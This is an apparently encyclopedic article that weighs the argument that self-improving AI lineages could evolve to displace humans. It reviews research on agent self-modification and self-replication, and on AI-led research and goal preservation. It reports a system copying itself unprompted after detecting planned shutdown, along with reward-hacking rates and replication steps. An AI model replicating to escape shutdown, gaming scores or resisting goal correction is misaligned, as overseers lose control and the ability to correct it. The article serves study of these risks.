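# Self-improving AI lineages and the scenario in which they treat humans as expendable

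## The scenario and the evolutionary terms it uses

Developers usually build an artificial intelligence (AI) system by copying or modifying an earlier one, or by using an earlier one to help design it. Systems connected in this way form a lineage, and each step from a system to its successor is a generation. Some AI safety researchers argue that such lineages could evolve, much as animals and plants do, and that the result could be very bad for people.

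In rough outline, the scenario begins with people breeding large numbers of AI systems, keeping the ones that perform best, and handing over more and more of the work of building successors to the systems themselves. Some differences between the systems affect how many descendants each one leaves, and traits that bring more descendants become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them. After many generations, the prevailing systems pursue goals that have little to do with human interests, can run without human help, and treat humanity as dispensable.

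Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known recent version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he argues that competition will tend to favour selfish systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that the case is not compelling as it stands. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take the danger seriously in *Evolvable AI* (2026), but distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not.

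### Six premises

The argument needs six premises, each of which could turn out false.

1. AI systems can copy and redesign themselves over many generations. This fails if people must carry out some essential step each time, or if the improvements run out after a few rounds.
2. Their goals do not stay tied to what people intended. This fails if developers or the systems themselves can reliably carry the intended goals over into each successor.
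3. Competition favours variants that serve their own spread. This fails if the variants that serve people best also leave the most descendants.
4. Human choice of which AIs reproduce does not prevent this. This fails if people keep control of reproduction and can tell which systems really serve them.
5. The lineages stop depending on people. This fails if chips, power or repairs go on requiring human work that machines cannot replace.
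6. They then displace or remove people. This fails if independent systems have no reason to take what people need, or if people can still stop them.

The conclusion follows only if all six premises hold, so the argument is more fragile than any one premise suggests. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion about a 26% chance. But the premises are not independent. Systems that redesign themselves without help already depend less on people, so anyone who accepts premise 1 should also think premise 5 more likely.

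AI could still be dangerous if one of the scenario's premises were false, because a single badly designed system might do great harm without competition or evolution. There is also an older argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself, because survival helps with almost any goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry, a critic of the scenario, illustrates this argument with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry thinks the argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. Natural selection, by contrast, is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and he finds it strange that debates about AI have neglected it.

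### What "expendable" means

The claim that people are expendable to AI systems could mean that the systems do not need them, because factories and power stations run without human labour. It could also mean that the systems give human interests no weight, or that they actively remove people. None of these claims entails another. A system that gives human interests no weight may still leave people alone, because removing them would take effort or resources or because it depends on their work. A system may also look after people it does not need, if that is among its goals.

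The three are easily confused in discussions of the scenario. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes two imaginary AI-run states in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, grows stronger and may take over its rival. The article adds that "eventually, it might decide to dispense with its humans altogether." It assumes from the start that humans are not needed, and uses competition to explain why the state that spends less on them wins. It gives no mechanism for the final step, removal, and says only that it might happen. Premise 5 is about need and premise 6 is about removal, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

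### Butler, Good, and Farmer and Belin

Most of these ideas are older than modern AI, and one is older than the computer. Samuel Butler obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about machines and evolution. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler proposed that machines had evolved through their usefulness to people, as animals and plants had through natural selection. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. He argued that people were creating their own successors in machines by "daily giving them greater power".

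Butler also wrote that humans would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that the machines would treat them kindly because they need people to build, feed and repair them. This would last only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and Butler thought people had an interest in developing them. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved. It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant it.

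Even while AI still depends on humans, that dependence is a weak reason to expect kindness. Butler counted the eating of meat as a net gain in happiness for livestock, so "kindness" might amount to very little. Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that a lineage may rely on human resources without gaining any competitive advantage from contributing to human welfare.

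The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of self-improvement. A machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nevertheless opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by saying that human survival depends on building one early. Good asks of the later machines, all designed by other machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The argument supports premise 1 without involving a population or competition, and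 it addresses premise 2 only through the proviso about docility.

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin combined evolution with self-design in a 1991 essay in *Artificial Life*. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms able to reproduce and evolve beyond their original form. At first people would edit the organisms' "genomes" for commercial purposes, much as they already revise the blueprints of cars. As the organisms became more intelligent, they would become able to edit their own. Farmer and Belin expected economic and political pressure to drive the process whether or not scientists studied it. Military uses worried them most, because people might be unable to dismantle self-reproducing war machines even if everyone agreed to try. But the essay is also more hopeful than later retellings suggest. Farmer and Belin thought the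 successors might be "glorious, enlightened creatures", and that rejecting artificial life without deeper thought would show a shallow anthropocentrism.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The AI lineages in this scenario would evolve by natural selection if they met three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Members of the population must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). These conditions don't require genes or even living things. Lewontin cites experiments in which bare RNA molecules, copied in a test tube with an enzyme, evolved. When a chemical that interferes with copying was present, a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1 minutes. Without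 the chemical, both doubled every minute. A variant's fitness depends on its surroundings, and this would also be true of AI.

Selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. So a variant can take over a population without harming its rivals or taking anything from them.

For AI systems, variation means differences in traits like goals, planning ability and tools. Hendrycks expects a lot of it, since companies, armies and individuals will want systems suited to their own purposes. If everyone ran identical copies of one model, there would be no differences among the copies for selection to act on.

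Unequal reproduction means that some systems leave more running copies, or more successors built from them, than others. Switching off poor performers is not enough by itself. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, treats a population in which some members die and none reproduce as undergoing only part of the process of natural selection. Hendrycks also counts imitation as a way of spreading, and gives the example of Microsoft replacing Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same underlying technology as its rival, Google's Chrome.

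Heredity is obvious when someone copies a model's files, but less clear when developers train a new model from scratch. Hendrycks says the condition still holds, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments. But Godfrey-Smith's test requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. If rival companies train on similar data with similar methods, a new model might resemble its competitors about as closely as its predecessor. Heredity would then be weak, at least for traits that come from the shared data.

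Godfrey-Smith also applies the conditions to each trait separately. Premise 3 therefore requires showing that AI systems vary in their tendency to promote their own spread at others' expense, that successors inherit this tendency, and that systems with more of it spread more. It is easy to show the same three things about accuracy, but that would not show that AI evolves to promote its own spread at others' expense.

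Copying alone does not produce evolution. Computer viruses already copied themselves when Farmer and Belin wrote, but random changes to their code almost always broke them, so improvements had to come from human programmers. The changes do not have to be random, however. Godfrey-Smith allows for selection among designed variants and makes no fundamental distinction between natural and artificial selection. When people choose which AI systems to copy, selection still occurs, and their choices are part of the environment in which it happens.

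### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose 1% of a population of AI systems has some inherited trait, and each system with the trait leaves 10% more descendants per generation than the others. There is then one system with the trait for every 99 without it, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After *t* generations the share with the trait is

1.1^*t* / (1.1^*t* + 99).

The share reaches half when 1.1^*t* equals 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. It is still only 9% after 24 generations, but reaches 99% after about 96.

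How long that takes depends on the length of a generation. If agent code produces a new version every hour, 48 generations take two days. If trained models take three months to a year to replace, the same 48 generations take 12 to 48 years. Hendrycks makes the more general point that the number of generations matters, not the absolute time.

A type can spread through a population just by reproducing faster. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but one type does so sooner. If the fast type splits every day and the slow type every two days, the fast type grows from 1% to half of the population in about 13 days, even though every individual leaves the same number of offspring. An AI lineage that produces successors faster could overtake its rivals in the same way.

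A constant 10% advantage is convenient to assume but probably unrealistic for trained models. Over 12 years or more, developers would have time to notice the trait, and a new design might well replace both types before either took over. The two-day case is more worrying because it leaves people little time to react, but it applies only where a whole cycle of copying, testing and replacement takes an hour. Advantages can also be much larger than 10%. Lewontin describes a plant in which pollen carrying one form of a gene outdoes pollen carrying the other by 2.7 to 1. At that rate, a type would go from 1% to half of the population in fewer than five generations.

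### Selection and self-improvement

In the example, the population changes because one kind of system becomes more common, though no individual system changes. Good's machine, by contrast, improves by redesign and would do so even without rivals. A system that rewrites itself a hundred times has a lineage, and its goals may shift along the way, but selection plays a part only if variants with different numbers of descendants exist side by side.

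Farmer and Belin placed a third process between the two. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not pass a longer neck on to its young, though the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought it did. People do pass on what they learn through culture, so culture has changed far faster than genes. An artificial organism might likewise pass on changes to its own design. In Farmer and Belin's example, a giraffe notices that its offspring could use longer necks and engineers them that way.

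Lo and Zhao (2026) model this comparison mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their Darwinian version, each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour, and the population adapts only as the better-suited lineages grow. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. In the example above, a trait that began at one in a million would need about 145 generations to reach half the population. In the Lamarckian version, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so adaptation does not have to wait for a rare type to multiply. In the version they call agent-directed, systems also generate variants of themselves, test them, keep the best and decide how many to try. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution is the slowest.

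This creates a tension between premises 1 and 3. The better AI systems become at redesigning themselves, the less their traits need to result from selection. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about evolution in general, saying that selection may still occur when variation is directed but may explain less. Selection would still act between lineages, favouring those that redesign themselves in ways that leave more descendants. The scope for this selection depends on how much of the copying and redesign AI systems can do without people.

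## Whether AI systems can copy and redesign themselves

Premise 1 covers four abilities. An AI system might copy itself onto another machine, rewrite its own code, design or train a better successor, or keep a line of descendants going without using people's computers, electricity or money. Experiments have shown that AI systems can copy themselves and rewrite their own code, though mostly in settings researchers built for the purpose. AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building successors, but people still choose most of the goals. Nobody has shown a lineage that sustains itself without human resources.

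A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A computer virus copies itself but does not improve, and a system that is very good at redesigning itself may be able to run only on its developer's machines.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment in self-modification, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* tests changes instead.

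The system evolves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and organises its work. In this experiment, only the program could change. The run began with one simple agent that could execute commands and edit files, and then repeated the following steps.

1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many children are less likely to, but every agent keeps some chance.
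3. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts tasks from a coding benchmark, starting with ten and going on to more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

A new agent does not have to beat its parent to stay in the archive. This was useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

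After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks tested from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were fairly mundane, such as letting the agent replace a piece of text instead of a whole file, or having it try a task several times and pick the best attempt. Most of the benefit remained when Zhang and colleagues substituted a newer model that had played no part in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The scores are out of date, since newer models come close to solving all of SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But the experiment shows that an agent can improve a great deal by rewriting the program around a fixed model.

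Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. It made progress early on, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents were better at making further agents as well as at solving tasks. Recursive self-improvement requires this, since a system must improve itself or build a better successor, and the result must do the same again.

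The population meets Lewontin's three conditions: the agents differ, high scorers tend to have more children, and children inherit most of their parent's code. But Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping agents, which the agents could not change, so the process looks more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. They imagine later versions that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this out because of the computing it would take. Even without that step, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

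Later systems choose parents differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This criterion is somewhat closer to biological fitness because it depends on descendants, though it uses their scores rather than their number.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

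*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a similar loop that the company Weco AI built for agents that do AI research, such as training models and improving algorithms. One agent proposes a rewrite of the best research agent found so far. The rewritten agent then works through a set of research tasks on a fixed budget, so it cannot score higher by spending more. AIDE² keeps the new agent only if its solutions score higher on data that it never sees.

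AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven, and the best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent. However, two more runs of the same procedure kept fewer rewrites, two in one run and four in the other.

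The loop also reduced reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The starting agent did this in 55% of cases on a separate family of programming tasks and the final agent in 32%, although the selection rule did not measure reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible. The hidden data may have helped, since an agent would have gained nothing from tricks that raised only the visible score.

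The experiment was less recursive than its title suggests, because the evolved agents did not make the improvements themselves. For all eight days, the agent that Weco's engineers had built proposed the rewrites, and it ran on a more capable model than the agents it was rewriting.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing part in a separate "ignition test", in which the best agent from the first half of the run proposed the rewrites. They compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but they consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

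The two experiments are compatible because they used different comparisons. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolved agents were better at making further improvements than a deliberately simple agent was. AIDE² used a harder test, comparing its evolved agent with a strong agent designed by people, and the evolved agent did not clearly pass. For self-improvement to accelerate, agents would have to keep passing this harder test. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improvement, likewise finds that progress on research tasks in existing studies has not yet led to sustained growth in research ability.

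AIDE² also gives a rough idea of how long a generation lasts. It tried a rewrite about every two hours but kept one only about every 27 hours. If each kept version counts as a generation, the 48 generations in the earlier example would take about 55 days.

### Copying onto other machines

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine ran in isolated environments and did not need to set up copies of themselves elsewhere. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether AI systems can do this in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They combined 32 language models with the same agent program and told each resulting system to replicate itself. They mainly chose models with public weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A system built on a closed model cannot copy its own weights if it can use the model only through the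 developer's servers.

Each system received login details for a service that provided a new container, a sealed-off virtual computer. It then had to gain access, transfer its files, install the necessary software and start both the model and the agent program. Pan and colleagues gave no instructions for these steps and deliberately left some of the required software off the list. A trial counted as a success if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a tester's greeting.

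Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded seven times. One system with a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded three times. More capable models generally did better, with a correlation of about 0.69 between general ability and success rate. The models date from 2024 and January 2025, so the results are probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

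The conditions were easy because the researchers asked for the copy, provided the login details and hardware, and nobody tried to stop the process. Pan and colleagues also report successes in harder settings. In one, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. That is more worrying because it concerns what systems might do unprompted, but we can't tell from a successful case how often this would happen.

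According to Live in the Future, the research group Palisade found in May 2026 that a recent AI model replicated itself in about four out of five attempts.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, examined whether copies of AI models could run on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. The test left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers,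 Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

### Keeping a lineage going

Autonomous replication involves more than making a copy. Black, Stickland and colleagues divided it into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and persisting there long term. In their tests, which are older than Anthropic's, five leading models succeeded at many parts of this process but posed no credible threat overall. Pan and colleagues' experiment mostly concerns setting up the copy. It provides little evidence about obtaining resources, because the researchers supplied them, and none about persisting for months.

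Whether a self-copying AI system persists depends on how fast it copies itself compared with how fast people remove the copies. Zhou and Freeman think a replicator on household devices might double in number every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. If people removed half of the copies every three days, the number would not grow. They point out that there would be no central place to switch such a system off, so people would have to remove it device by device.

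Even a replicator that won this race would run on devices that people made and electricity that people generate. It would no longer need human permission, so its lineage could evolve outside human control, as rats do in cities. But the lineage still could not survive without people.

Unlike the self-improving agents, the replicators in these tests did not need to vary, because Pan and colleagues required a copy to have the same functions as the original. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine varied but stayed where their developers put them. An uncontrolled lineage that evolved would have to both copy itself and vary, and no experiment described here tested that combination. A television box has far too little computing power to train a new language model, though a replicator might still rewrite its agent program or download a better model that people had released.

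### How much AI research AI now does

Training a successor is a far larger job than editing an agent program. The best evidence on it comes from AI companies, which have direct access to the data but also an interest in how the results look. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

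Estimates of the real gain are lower and less certain. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat smaller. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites this alongside another self-reported estimate of about two times and notes that both reports advise a great deal of caution. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

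Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR warns that success on small or textbook problems may not carry over to the highly optimised methods that leading developers use.

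Anthropic has also tried a more open-ended project, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

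Choosing what to work on is still the main human contribution. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, these percentages are weak evidence that Claude has better judgement than researchers, and the improvement between models is more informative.

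In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Leading research is closer to what premise 1 requires than writing code is, so the 26% is a better indicator than the 80%. Leading 26% of the work is still far from designing and training a successor alone. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks this could happen soon, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

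### How fast self-improvement could go

In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good assumed that each machine could design a better one. How fast the machines would improve depends on whether they get better at research more quickly than the research gets harder.

Suppose each round of improvement makes an AI system 10% faster at research. If each round also requires 5% more work than the last, it takes about 5% less time, and progress speeds up. If each round requires 20% more work, it takes about 9% more time, and progress slows down. A small difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore determine whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham study a more careful version of this question in a paper that METR summarised in July 2026.

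The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that diminishing returns will probably outweigh the gains from self-improvement. Good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so steady progress takes more and more effort, and a single slow step can hold up everything else. For example, if AI did a share *s* of research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is only 1.35 times as fast when *s* is 26%, and ten times when it is 90%. Real gains could be larger, because AI also speeds up the work that people lead.

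Anthropic answers this kind of objection by saying that most progress in AI comes from scaling things up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that AI can do much of this. It also reports that none of the capabilities it measures has started to level off, but accepts that they might, or that shortages of chips and energy could slow progress. Srikanth and colleagues start from the premise that research has diminishing returns and hope that self-improvement will counter them. Their ignition test tried to find out whether it does, but the result was inconclusive.

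Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 made the dispute more urgent. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. One might expect an acceleration like this if AI systems were starting to speed up AI research.

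In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, pointing out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. The jump could have come from fixing that problem, which would have let OpenAI apply two years of human research at once and then use computing power that had gone untapped. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone rules it out. If it is right, the fast decline should slow as the backlog is used up, whereas if AI is driving the decline, it should continue or get steeper. With less than a year of data since the change, it is too early to tell.

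Loss also leaves out part of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, observes that on a broader measure, an index combining many benchmarks, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit AI coding agents for the later change, but agents were too weak to explain the earlier one. Both changes may reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning at each company. On other measures of capability, Epoch AI found a speed-up around the time of the first reasoning models, but it found none on a test that gives models few attempts and no outside tools.

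Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are quickly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Forecasts still differ widely. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

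Premise 1 could be true even if Erdil is right, because it requires many generations but not fast ones. Diminishing returns would be a problem for it only if they stopped redesign, and even then copies that differed from one another could keep evolving without becoming more capable. Speed matters more for premise 4, which depends on people having time to react.

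## Whether goals survive repeated self-improvement

Premise 2 is that a lineage's goals end up differing from what people intended. The first system might have the wrong goals and pass them on to all its descendants, or it might have the right goals and its descendants might lose them. Reliable goal preservation, in which a system ensures that its successors keep its present goals, would therefore help people if the original goals were good and make matters worse if they were bad.

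Theorists have mostly asked whether an advanced system would try to preserve its goals, and whether it could. Experiments on current models have the more modest aim of measuring how memory, experience and training data change a system's behaviour. A change in behaviour is only weak evidence of a change in goals.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the standard argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008) and in a short talk based on it, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He considers any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Rewriting its own software is an unusually important action because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A better algorithm permanently improves the system's results, but a change that subtly alters its goal does permanent damage, as judged by its current goal.

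Suppose a system's goal is to make paperclips, and it can make ten a day for ten days. If it keeps that goal, it makes 100 paperclips. If it changes its goal to baking cakes after the first day, it makes only ten. It compares these two futures while its goal is still paperclips, so it gives no weight to the cakes, even if it could bake thousands.

Omohundro expects such a system to foresee that its later versions will also modify themselves, and that they can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. A goal buried in complicated code is easy to damage by accident, so the system has reason to study itself closely and write its goals down explicitly. He thinks the natural form is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

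Omohundro allows three exceptions, which he calls odd cases. A utility function might refer to itself in a way that rewards changing it, or might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. A system might also make itself want to retaliate and let its rivals see this, so that they believe its threats. The retaliation case would be less odd among competing systems, where a believable threat could be very useful. The system would have good reasons to change its goals, but the change would be real, so its descendants might keep retaliating long after the rival had gone.

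### Whether intelligence is enough

According to the claim called instrumental convergence, systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as survival, resources, self-improvement and keeping their goals. Gallow tests this claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices those desires would make more likely.

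In one example, an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, *a* and *b*, or change its desires, in which case it will certainly choose *a*. There are three possible futures: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If the value the agent places on each future is an independent draw from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so the agent keeps them two times in three. With ten outcomes, it would keep them ten times in eleven.

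Gallow agrees with Omohundro that agents tend to preserve their goals, at least in many decisions. This tendency comes from keeping options open, and Gallow gives a case where it fails. An agent wants to press the left button as often as possible, but pressing it makes the agent want to press the right button instead, and pressing the right button restores the original desire. The agent does best by letting its desires change repeatedly.

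Gallow finds no similar tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement. If anything, random desires slightly favour avoiding self-improvement, because they favour choices that leave less to chance and an agent can't be sure what it will do once it is much more intelligent. He also points out that a choice can become more likely and still be unlikely. His result gives some support to the idea that an advanced system would resist changes to its goals, but much less to the idea that it would be dangerous. It also assumes random desires, which Gallow grants for the sake of argument. He thinks a system trained for a task might well be more likely to want to do that task than to have one of the countless other possible desires.

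Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that rationality requires a system to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. But they argue that a system which drops a goal never fails at anything it is trying to do, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

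The critic seems to be right about Marian as most people would imagine her. But another exchange in the discussion shows that the disagreement is about what kind of agent is involved. An agent can score every future day by the goal it has today, or score each day by whatever goal it will have on that day. In the paperclip example, the first kind of agent compares 100 paperclips with ten and keeps its goal. The second kind would count the cakes too, and would gladly swap its goal for one that is easier to achieve. Both could be extremely intelligent. Southan and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build agents that judge the future by their present goals, but they say this would result from how people build AI, not from rationality alone.

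Boudry makes a related objection with more attention to engineering. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (Human Progress, 2026), he argues that people expect AI systems to have lasting, unconditional goals because evolved animals do. A chess program tries to win, but it doesn't resist being switched off just before checkmate. Developers can give an AI system goals that apply only while it is running and that people can change at any time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that chess programs have grown stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation can come only from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

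The chess program cannot represent being switched off, so its indifference to shutdown is poor evidence about systems that plan over long periods and can reason about their own future. Boudry is more convincing when he says that nothing about intelligence itself forces a system to have unconditional goals. But his solution assumes that developers can reliably give a system the goals they choose, and a large part of premise 2 is that they cannot. He suggests, for example, setting a system's reward to zero whenever it resists shutdown. That controls what training rewards, but the system may learn something different from what training was meant to teach.

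The design Boudry recommends also has a drawback. A system that doesn't resist people changing its goals may not resist accidental changes either. People could easily correct such a lineage, but they would have to do it themselves, because the systems would have no reason of their own to guard against drift.

### The Löbian obstacle

A system that wants to preserve its goals still has to know that its successor will pursue them. If the successor is more intelligent, the system can't check every decision in advance, because it would have to be as capable as the successor to do so. It has to trust the way the successor makes decisions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that this trust is surprisingly hard to establish when it must rest on a mathematical proof.

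Suppose a parent system takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe, meaning consistent with its goals. All its proofs use a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules. It is considering a successor that follows the same policy and also uses *T*. The parent might reason as follows.

1. The successor will act only if it has proved in *T* that the action is safe.
2. So if the successor opens a valve, say, then *T* proves that opening the valve is safe.
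3. Whatever *T* proves is true.
4. So if the successor opens the valve, opening the valve is safe.

The trouble is step 3. The parent has to prove each step in *T*, so *T* would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out. For any statement *P*,

if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* already proves *P*.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only when it can also prove *P* itself. If it could prove this for every statement *P*, it could prove every statement, including that every action is safe and that 0 = 1. The 0 = 1 case is a version of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Proving "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that *T* contains no contradictions, and a consistent system of this kind can't prove that about itself.

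The parent can still approve opening the valve if it finds its own proof that doing so is safe. But then it is checking the successor's decisions one at a time, and it built the successor to avoid that.

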